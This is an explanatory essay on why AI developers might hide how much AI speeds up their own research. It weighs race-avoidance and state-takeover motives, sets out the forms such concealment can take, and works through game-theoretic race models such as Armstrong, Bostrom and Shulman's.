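# Keeping AI Research Acceleration Quiet: Race Avoidance and Fear of State Takeover

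## What it means to keep AI research acceleration quiet

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, including writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Acceleration is the resulting speed-up in AI progress. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, increasingly automate their own research, and each has to decide how much of this automation to reveal to outsiders such as rivals, governments, the public, forecasters and independent researchers.

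Any company has business reasons to keep its research private, but two other motives make silence about AI research acceleration a wider concern. The first is race avoidance, where a developer may stay quiet because it worries that rivals will race harder if they learn of its speed-up. The second is fear of state takeover, where a developer may stay quiet to avoid any step by which a government gains control of its work, from imposed security rules to full nationalization.

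### Measuring the speed-up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion piece to the scenario *AI 2027*, measures how much AI speeds up AI research with the "AI R&D progress multiplier". The measure compares two hypothetical copies of a leading AI project, neither of which may add much computing power. One uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms, and the other may not use any AI system from after 2024. The multiplier is the number of weeks the second copy needs to match one week of the first copy's algorithmic progress, meaning progress at turning computing power into capability. If the second copy needs five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

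Algorithmic progress that would take human researchers alone a year takes 40 weeks with a multiplier of 1.3, 26 weeks with a multiplier of 2, and a little over ten weeks with a multiplier of 5. At that last pace, a government that expects a year to prepare for the next generation of models would have about a fifth of that time.

The multiplier is usually much smaller than the speed-up on any single task. Suppose a research project takes ten days, four spent writing code and six spent waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six days, an overall speed-up of about 1.7 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly about a future system that outperforms the best human coder. They suppose it speeds up coding about a hundredfold and guess an overall multiplier of 5. They say their forecast relies heavily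 on intuitive judgment, and they replaced the model behind it in December 2025, but the definition of the multiplier is useful even if the numbers change.

It also leaves out hardware. If half of ordinary AI progress came from adding computing power, and that half did not speed up, a multiplier of 5 would make overall AI progress three times as fast.

Measures of acceleration differ. In a survey of forecasters run with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, defined a "3X acceleration" by the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR had worded the definition carefully but still saw signs that some participants understood it differently. Anthropic's figure, cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), is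 for staff productivity, which rose fourfold on average among those using its Mythos Preview model. A developer could therefore truthfully deny a threefold acceleration under one definition while having it under another.

### Inside before outside

Outsiders can miss all this because of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, limits the term to systems available only to the developer. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) adds that this exclusive use can be temporary or last for a model's whole life. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model.

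Every model stays inside the company that built it for some time before anyone else sees it. The primer claims that the most advanced models will stay there longer, and some of them permanently. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company in internal use than as a product. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The leading developer would then have the best automated researchers and would extend its lead, which gives it good reason not to sell them to competitors. Stix and colleagues also expect that if racing becomes unsustainable, companies may withhold both models and information about them, in effect "cooling" the race.

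Stix and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that companies sometimes keep models private for a long time, but not why they do. Stix and colleagues praise the Voice Engine delay as caution.

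Pistillo finds signs that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed in a risk report that it had an unreleased model, "Model 2", stronger than its Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). The clearest account of what a private period before release is worth is a 5 September post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, reproduced in Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026). He called the GPT-6 Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and wrote that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months. This is one manager's remark about product plans, not a measured speedup. Still, customers and rivals learned of the advantage only after the private period had ended.

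The primer's forecast has held up, but insiders now give a reason the primer did not stress. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

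The rules on internal deployment have also changed. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Charnock and colleagues later listed California's SB 53, which makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, New York's RAISE Act, with its own confidential quarterly summaries, and a European code of practice that calls for information on how developers use a model to build others. They criticize the Californian and European rules for not specifying what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose. They also note that METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint risk assessment. None of this existed when the primer came out, and most of it informs officials and evaluators rather than the public.

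In an interview study conducted in August and September 2025, 17 of 25 leading AI researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, out of public view. The 25 included nine academics, seven researchers at frontier developers, four who had left such companies, three others from industry, and two from nonprofits. The other eight did not necessarily expect public release, because the study also had categories for conditional answers and for no clear position.

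The main reason for keeping such systems inside was the competitive edge in research. The reasons on the other side were more varied:

- In six interviews the researchers pointed to differences in business model and culture. A company that lives on selling access to its models can't easily stop, while a lab inside a large technology firm has more freedom to hold back, and some leaders value openness for its own sake.
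- In four, they argued that customers in other fields know uses for a strong model that an AI company would never find, so selling pays better than hoarding. Some added that a developer could sell a weakened version and keep the best one.
- In three, they doubted that any lead would last, since employees change jobs, spies steal and other teams make the same discoveries.

The sample was not random and one person devised the codes, so the seventeen can't represent the whole field. The objection about leaks applies to any plan to stay quiet, whatever the motive, because a developer that can't keep a method from spreading will probably struggle to hide that it has one.

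### The method and the fact

A developer that has found a way to speed up AI research could hide two things. The first is its method, including which models do which jobs in the training pipeline, how staff check the output, and what failed along the way. This is a trade secret, and hardly anyone expects a company to publish it. The second is the fact that the speed-up works, which is called existence information. A rival that learns only this fact still has to find a method itself, but it can commit people and computing power without first wondering whether the effort is hopeless.

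Charnock and colleagues give the example of a developer disclosing that it has moved a large share of its computing power to internal use. The disclosure would reveal no technique, but competitors "may feel compelled to accelerate" their own AI research in response. The usual remedy for sensitive disclosures, a high-level summary without the details, would protect the method but still reveal the shift. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest sharing figures that could make a race worse only with regulators, or with third parties who have signed confidentiality agreements.

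The dispute over quiet acceleration is about existence information, the fact that the acceleration is happening. Trade secrecy alone would not require a company to hide this, since it could announce a multiplier of 3 and keep the techniques behind it secret. Anthropic did something similar with Model 2 when it disclosed that a stronger model existed without offering it to anyone.

### The forms quiet can take

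The simplest way to keep AI research acceleration quiet is to say nothing about it. Safe Superintelligence says its one goal and one product is a safe superintelligence, and it plans no earlier launches that would show outsiders its progress. Stix and colleagues think the company will very likely keep every system it builds before reaching that goal internal.

A lab that delays disclosure still reveals the fact eventually. The standard example is GPT-4, which OpenAI kept private for six months, and a delay of that length matters more as research speeds up. If AI made algorithmic progress 5 times faster, six months of private use would produce about two and a half years of progress at the human-only rate.

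Understatement means disclosing something, but less than the truth. A developer whose multiplier is 3 might tell the press that its engineers have seen "some productivity gains." Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check its reports. They think the temptation to do so is weak, because the safety frameworks that California requires leave a written record for regulators to consult later. But the record deters a company only if someone is able to discover the understatement.

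Vague wording is harder to catch. In passages that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic wrote that provisional internal use of Opus 4.6 saw "increasingly broad uptake as time went on," and that staff had used Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. Nothing suggests that either statement is false, but neither gives a date or a number of users, and an outsider couldn't estimate a speed-up from them. The vagueness may just come from people writing long technical documents in a hurry.

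In selective disclosure, a developer tells some audiences what it withholds from others. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes an example: Google gave the US government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model and released it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts while the public waited. Google was restricting a product rather than hiding a research speed-up, but the same arrangement would work for a progress multiplier.

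The last form is the false statement, such as an executive telling a legislative committee that the company's models play no part in its research when they do. This is the most dangerous form for the company, because one former employee with a document can expose it. A publicly traded company that misleads investors also risks breaking securities law.

A company can give a reason for each of these, and that reason may be a pretext, meaning a respectable explanation that hides the real one. Google said it was holding Argon back to avoid misuse by hackers, and that may be the whole story. But outsiders would have trouble telling, because a company guarding its lead or avoiding a race could hold back a model in the same way and give the same explanation.

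### Audiences and motives

Who the company is hiding from matters as much as how it hides. Domestic and foreign rivals can respond to news of acceleration by moving their own computing power into automation. For American developers, the foreign rivals are mainly Chinese companies, whose government may also step in. The developer's own government has powers that no competitor has. In June 2026, The Standard reports, the US government made Anthropic briefly cut off access to models it had already released, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. The public has little direct control over a developer, but it can pressure the officials who do. Forecasters, who estimate when AI will reach certain abilities, have no power over anyone, but their estimates reach all the other audiences, so keeping information from forecasters also affects everyone who relies on them.

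It is hard to inform one of these groups without informing the others. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it wrote the filing for investors, but news organisations promptly summarised it for everyone else.

The race-avoidance argument for keeping quiet is mainly about how rivals would react. It assumes that companies speed up, or cut safety work, when they believe a competitor is pulling away. A developer that announces a large multiplier tells its competitors that automation is worthwhile and that they are behind. They put much more computing power into automating their own research, the first developer sees its lead shrink and speeds up in turn, and everyone has less time for safety. According to the argument, the rivals would have kept to their old pace without the announcement. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what they already suspect, and Kokotajlo, for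 one, has changed his mind about it.

A company that fears state takeover has reason to keep information from the government, and from the public so far as voters can push the government to act. Revealing that AI systems do much of its research with little human supervision may lead people to ask who should control that research. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing high autonomy or limited oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. They admit that confidential reporting doesn't help here, because the regulator may be the one who finds the practice alarming. The June suspension makes the fear easier to understand, though it affected released products and stopped well short of the government running a company's research. Google's voluntary offer of Argon to the government also shows that developers don't always try to hide from the state.

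Companies also have commercial motives, which can favor either secrecy or publicity. Sottiaux's remark about Astra shows why a company might keep a strong research tool to itself even if it weren't worried about races or nationalization. A company raising money has a reason to publicize its progress, because investors pay for growth, and saying that its models are building their successors promises a lot of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Anthropic also had to list the plan's dangers in the filing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it told prospective shareholders that new models might arrive too quickly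 for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

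## The argument that silence avoids a race

The case for hiding acceleration from rivals rests on five premises:

1. Rivals do not already know, or do not believe, that AI research automation works.
2. If they learned that it works, they would invest more in it or cut safety work to keep up.
3. A harder race makes disaster more likely.
4. The developer can keep the secret long enough to matter.
5. The harm that silence avoids is greater than the harm it does.

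The argument for silence depends on all five, but each can be partly true. For example, rivals may know that automation works but still underrate it. Silence then keeps some information from them, but less than its defenders hope.

### Why the bare fact is valuable

Revealing that a technology exists may be dangerous even without the technical details. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes a "data hazard", the danger in specific details such as a weapon blueprint, from an "idea hazard", the danger in a general idea without the details. A well-prepared team that hears of the idea of a fission bomb may be able to work out the rest without further guidance. Proof that somebody has already succeeded makes others more likely to try.

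Knowing where a leader's speed-up came from helps rivals decide what to try first. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for speeding up its research, thinks each is equally likely to be the one that works, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them one after another, it will find the right one after eleven months on average. If it hears that the leader got a large speed-up from letting AI systems choose which experiments to run, it can test that idea first and finish in two months. The news saves nine months, and the leader's detailed method could save at most the other two. A real company would test several ideas at once, and the news would then save most of the computing power needed for the tests.

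This argument assumes that the rival doesn't know which idea to pursue. If every developer already has its best people working on the same idea, the announcement saves them no time or effort.

### Do rivals already know?

As worded, the first premise is false of any serious competitor in 2026. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier. The ambition to automate AI research is public too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, an interview study with 25 researchers, that OpenAI's chief scientist has described automated researchers as a goal and that a leading machine learning conference scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

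It is easier to defend the weaker claim that rivals know automation helps but not how much. A company whose own progress multiplier is still small can't tell from experience whether a competitor has done much better. Even well-informed people disagree about where automation leads. Field and colleagues found academic researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies, so a credible figure from inside a developer could still change minds.

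Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", where drawing attention to an idea adds risk even if the idea is already public, because it helps someone with many options narrow the choice. But he warns that clumsy concealment often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden thing is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that suddenly stopped reporting its research productivity, after doing so with every new model, would give its rivals a similar hint.

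### Would the news make rivals race harder?

Some evidence supports the second premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that rush out releases after a competitor's breakthrough, often cutting short planned safety evaluations. Testing less improves a company's expected market position, so others feel pressure to test less too, and all of them end up doing less safety work than they would like. A 2026 laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, also supports the premise, though its main findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race.

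The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI, before launching the model, asked forecasters with strong track records how different launch plans would affect "acceleration risk". OpenAI uses the term for racing that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and shortens AI timelines. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI launched without the extra six months. It also reported learning from recent launches that quiet communication can do little to reduce acceleration when people can try a striking new ability for themselves.

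That exception may not apply to AI research automation. Outsiders can't try a company's internal research system the way customers could try GPT-4, so they depend much more on what the company says. A quiet approach should therefore work better here than it did for a chatbot. However, these were forecasts about a product launch, and nobody can check what would have happened under a different plan.

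In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why beliefs about rivals matter so much. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. They assign rough values to the four possible outcomes when two states each choose whether to race. Holding back is worth 3 if the other state holds back and 0 if it races. Racing is worth 3 if the other state holds back and 1 if it races too. Racing is therefore worth 1 more than holding back if the rival races and the same if it doesn't, so for a state that puts the probability of its rival racing at p, racing is worth p more. They intend only the ordering of the numbers to be taken seriously, but that is enough to show that news of a rival racing makes racing more attractive.

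They deny that any rival is certain to race or that a race to AGI was under way when they wrote. They cite low government investment in cutting-edge systems, the movement of talent between labs and countries, and the many models that anyone could download. A country that races could therefore cause the race it fears. They draw no conclusion about secrecy from this, and recommend cooperation and perhaps deterrence. Their evidence dates from 2025 and is mostly about governments, which may behave differently from companies that already compete for customers.

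### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, once accepted the race-avoidance argument. He later abandoned it and explained why in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 after he had kept it in draft for a year.

He used to think that openness about AGI development would be bad for humanity because it would set off an intense race. The winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to take power and resources from others. Announcing milestones would make this worse by pushing rivals to speed up. He also thought the best protection against bad people seizing power was for good people to reach AGI first, which is another reason for them to keep their lead secret.

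He came to think that the race was, to a significant extent, happening anyway. Rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless" of what anyone announced. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out what was going on whether or not the American public did, and compared this to the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thought a serious slowdown would require international agreement. He also decided he had underrated the danger of concentrated power, since even well-meaning people might abuse it in the chaos he expected.

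Kokotajlo said he was not confident in all this, though more confident in it than in any particular policy. He still expects developers to act on the old argument, and predicts that leaders will hide AGI partly because they fear competitors would race harder if they knew. He thinks company leaders and the White House will exaggerate the downsides of openness. In his view, foreign adversaries would mostly learn things they have already stolen or that don't help them go faster.

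He claims that rivals can't go much faster, which would defeat the second premise for everyone. He also claims that spies will discover the secret, which defeats the fourth premise, but only for rivals with good spies.

A reader pressed this gap in the comments. American companies, the reader argued, don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so announcements could still speed up domestic rivals and open-weight projects, which publish their models for anyone to download. Kokotajlo had proposed publishing internal test results, giving outside researchers access to models and letting employees speak freely. The reader thought this would help competitors in three ways:

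- It would point them towards the right research direction.
- It would help them justify and raise very large investments.
- It would let them use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The reader suspected that the disagreement depended on how big this speed-up would be. Another commenter answered that the more important question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind. They also thought that investors and people in the industry already knew roughly what was happening. The first reader was sympathetic to the idea that openness would probably raise safety spending overall.

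The reply is strong for domestic rivals, although it addresses a much larger package than the bare announcement of a multiplier. Such an announcement wouldn't enable distillation, which requires access to the model. The other two channels remain, and both count against the claim that rivals are already at full speed. A company at the limit of its budget can still move computing power from customers to research, a trade-off that came up in ten of the interviews in Field and colleagues' study. Its budget can also grow. One startup founder told them that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and a competitor's proven speed-up is a good argument to present to investors. Kokotajlo may be right about how hard rivals try, but they could still work in a better direction or with more money.

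### Is a harder race more dangerous?

Most writers on AI risk accept the third premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build superintelligence would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A race would also draw resources away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. One of the 272 experts who rated risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported revising their scores after reading others' comments. This expert now attributed quite severe harms to competition, including pressure to proceed unwisely with recursive self-improvement. This was one expert's reasoning, not a finding of the study.

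People who favour racing object that safety research needs powerful models to study and, increasingly, to do the research, so slowing frontier development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this objection seriously but still conclude that racing would undermine safety research, because fast work leaves less room for care.

Another difficulty is that the argument favours whoever is in front. A more intense race is worse if the leader is careful and its rivals are not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. But the leader may be the reckless one, and its silence would then protect it from more careful competitors. A lead also reduces risk only if the developer uses some of it to be cautious, and Kokotajlo expects that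 leaders will instead use their secret systems to build stronger ones quickly.

### How long would the secret last?

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. If AI made algorithmic progress five times faster, even three months would bring more than a year of progress at the ordinary rate, so a short period of secrecy could matter a great deal. He expected companies to improve their security and isolate their most sensitive teams. Automated research also needs fewer people than earlier secret projects that became public, such as Google's Dragonfly and the US Defense Department's Project Maven, on which Google was a contractor. However, he thought a system that had to learn from millions of customers would be hard to hide.

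Silence may be hard to keep, however. Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Keeping secrets from states is harder still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say companies can't currently prevent a state from stealing their models. On a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, they place AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to level 4. A state that can copy a model can presumably also find out what the company uses it for.

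Bostrom also suggests, without offering data, that military secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows, so that nobody can hide much more than one generation of weapons. A leader that speeds up its research would then speed up its rivals' research too. If AI works the same way, acceleration would shorten the time that secrets last.

### What silence would have to outweigh

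The fifth premise has the least support, partly because its defenders rarely weigh the two sides. Bostrom says that his list of ways information can do harm does not cover how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. The main argument for the premise is that if a race could end in a catastrophe, even a small reduction in its likelihood would justify a good deal of secrecy.

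But silence can make a catastrophe more likely. Kokotajlo's main worry is that only a few dozen people would be checking whether the most powerful systems were trustworthy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that racing leads to secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a formal model that the longer rivals cannot see a firm's internal capabilities, the more that firm can gain by breaking an agreed slowdown.

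In its charter, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* quotes, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI could keep that promise only if it knew how close the other project was. If the other project stayed quiet to avoid provoking a race, it would also be hiding the information OpenAI needed to know when to stop competing.

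The premise also compares silence only with a public announcement. A developer that confided in a regulator or an outside evaluator might avoid most of the harm of both.

### What developers said and did

Anthropic made the clearest early statement of this motive in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

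The statement covers three kinds of restraint, and a developer can practise any of them without the others. Restraint in releasing keeps a model from customers and stops competitors from using or distilling it. Restraint in publishing protects methods. Restraint in claiming withholds existence information, and the race-avoidance argument depends on this kind. OpenAI's forecasters considered two of the three separately when they judged a later launch and a quieter one. A company that holds back its best research model but boasts about it keeps rivals from using the model but still tells them that it exists. So although many of Field and colleagues' interviewees predicted that companies will keep such models internal, this doesn't show that companies will keep quiet about them.

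Anthropic's delay shows how little one company can do alone, since OpenAI still released ChatGPT later that year. The race might have begun sooner without the delay, but this can't be tested. Anthropic's position was also hard to hold for long. In the same 2023 statement, it argued that serious safety research needed models near the frontier, which gave it a reason to follow each time its rivals advanced.

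The evidence on what Anthropic did next is partly second-hand. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader reported that an employee had described the plan as staying near but not at the front on capabilities, so as not to feed the race. The reader thought that Claude had nonetheless been ahead of anything public when it came out. In another LessWrong thread, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter who had asked Anthropic said the company denied having any policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and believed that Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it at release. People who spoke to Anthropic's leadership in 2022 had understood the earlier stance as a firm policy, but some employees have since described it as the strategy at the time and never a commitment.

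Anthropic later loosened a different pledge, its responsible scaling policy, to compete with other companies. In *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that under the policy the company would stop building systems if it thought their capabilities had outgrown its ability to control them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2 and made claims about it freely while holding back its release, which is nearly the reverse of what the race-avoidance argument recommends.

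OpenAI has also given acceleration risk as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. In a passage quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would significantly change its deployment plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and he listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms. Both statements are about releasing models, and neither promises silence about research.

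### Three cases

Suppose first that a developer has a multiplier of 5 and no competitor is above 1.5. Its rivals have seen nothing like this in their own labs, so they would learn something new from an announcement. Some might give up, as laggards do in certain economic models of races, but others would probably redirect their spending and cut corners to catch up. The first three premises look fairly good here. The company might also keep the secret from domestic competitors for some months, though probably not from a determined foreign state. The fifth premise is weaker, because only the company's own staff would be checking systems that improved five times faster than usual. The argument supports keeping the figure from competitors for a while, but not from a regulator who can protect it.

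Now suppose two companies are level, each with a multiplier of about 2. Each knows from its own work that automation is worthwhile, so neither would learn much about where to spend from the other's announcement. Silence may even make the race worse. If one company can't see the other's multiplier and assumes it is 4 to be safe, it will race harder than it would if the other published an honest, checkable figure. Silence would also make it harder for the two to agree on a slowdown. The argument for silence fails here, except when it covers a specific research direction that one company has found and the other hasn't tried.

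The remaining case, a leader whose rivals already suspect a speed-up, is closest to the situation in 2026. Suppose the leader has a multiplier of 3 and competitors guess between 2 and 4. They are already moving computing power into automation, and the leader's silence won't stop them. Confirmation would still have some effect, mostly on investors and boards that had dismissed the rumours as hype and might now approve more spending. Announcing a threefold speed-up would add little to what rivals believe, but a breakdown of which research tasks had sped up most would show them where to invest. To avoid a race, the leader therefore has a reason to withhold the breakdown but hardly any reason to hide the speed-up itself.

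## What race models and experiments say about revealing progress

The second premise of the case for silence is that rivals who learn of a speed-up will race harder and cut safety work. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study simplified versions of that claim since 2013, and their results depend a good deal on the assumptions. In some models the race is safer when competitors don't know where they stand, while in others the opposite is true.

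### A race with three information conditions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first released it as a report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

Each team is given a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, but this matters less when µ is larger. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can tie with the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest keeps all of its own. If µ is 10, dropping precautions helps a team very little.

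The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%, whatever precautions the losers took.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

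They solve the game under three conditions. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every capability.

The no-information case is the easiest to work through. Take two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1. Neither knows anything about its position, so both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5. The gain and loss balance when s is 0.5, so both teams choose that level and the risk of disaster is 50%.

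In the public case, the team with the higher capability always wins, but it has to give up safety to stay ahead. Call the gap between the two capabilities D. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D.
2. A follower that overtakes therefore gets slightly less than s − D, which is the chance that its own AI works.
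3. A follower that doesn't overtake gets (1 − e) × s, because the leader wins and its AI works with probability s.
4. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being greater than D / e.

The leader can keep a safety level of at most D / e or 1, whichever is smaller. At any higher level, the follower would cut its own precautions and win.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the capabilities are 0.7 and 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader keeps a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader kept 0.3, the follower could win by choosing a level just under 0.1, which would raise its chance of success from zero to almost 10%. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the gap is 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

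The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is one third, so the leader's average safety level is also one third and the average risk is 67%. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for n teams when µ is no greater than e, which is 1 − µ / (e × (n + 1)).

Learning the teams' positions increases the overall danger in this example because close races are common and dangerous. Teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.5. A leader that knows the gap can keep that level only if the gap is at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. Those races become safer when the teams learn their positions, but the other three quarters become more dangerous.

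### Silence is not the same as ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability. Keeping quiet doesn't create that condition, because a quiet developer still has private information about its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information condition as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that measures, even roughly, how much its own models speed up its research knows more than those groups did.

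With two teams and private information, each team's equilibrium safety level is its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1. When µ and e both equal 1, that is half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk is 67%. The risk is the same with public information, so staying quiet does not reduce it in this example.

Other values give different results. The table applies their formulas to two teams:

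| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Private information is safer than public information in the second row but more dangerous in the third. With private information, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only when every team is weak. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. As µ grows, the probability that all the teams are weak falls faster than the probability that the top two are close. Once µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk under private information to about a quarter with two teams, but cuts the risk under public information only to about half.

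Enmity matters because a follower that can accept the leader's victory has little reason to risk a disaster. Two American companies that would each accept the other's success might therefore be safer knowing where they stand, while two hostile states might not. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that teams share more knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to agree to slow down.

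More competitors also make the race more dangerous in most cases. With five teams and the values in the first row, the risk is 80% with no information and 83% in the other two conditions. Information makes little difference here because the race is already so dangerous.

### The winner-takes-all cliff

In this model, the team with the higher score wins with certainty, however small its lead. The LessWrong post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* argues that this assumption drives the race to the bottom. Each team's payoff jumps when its score passes its rival's, so a team that is just behind can secure a certain win by giving up a tiny amount of safety, which is always worth it. Its rival can then do the same.

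The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so that more work on capabilities raises a team's chance of winning gradually. It also drops the assumption that a trailing team is bound to lose. A team should then move resources from safety to capabilities only if the following holds:

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins instead)

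Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. Moving some staff from safety to capabilities would raise its chance of winning to 52%, a relative rise of 4%. If the move also cut its chance of a safe AI to 76%, a relative fall of 5%, the left side would be 1.25. The right side can't be more than 1, because in this model the most the company can lose from a rival's victory is everything it hoped to gain. The company should therefore keep those staff on safety, however much it dislikes the rival. If the move cut the chance of a safe AI only to 78.4%, the left side would be 0.5, and the move would benefit the company if it would lose more than about half of what it hoped to gain from a rival's victory.

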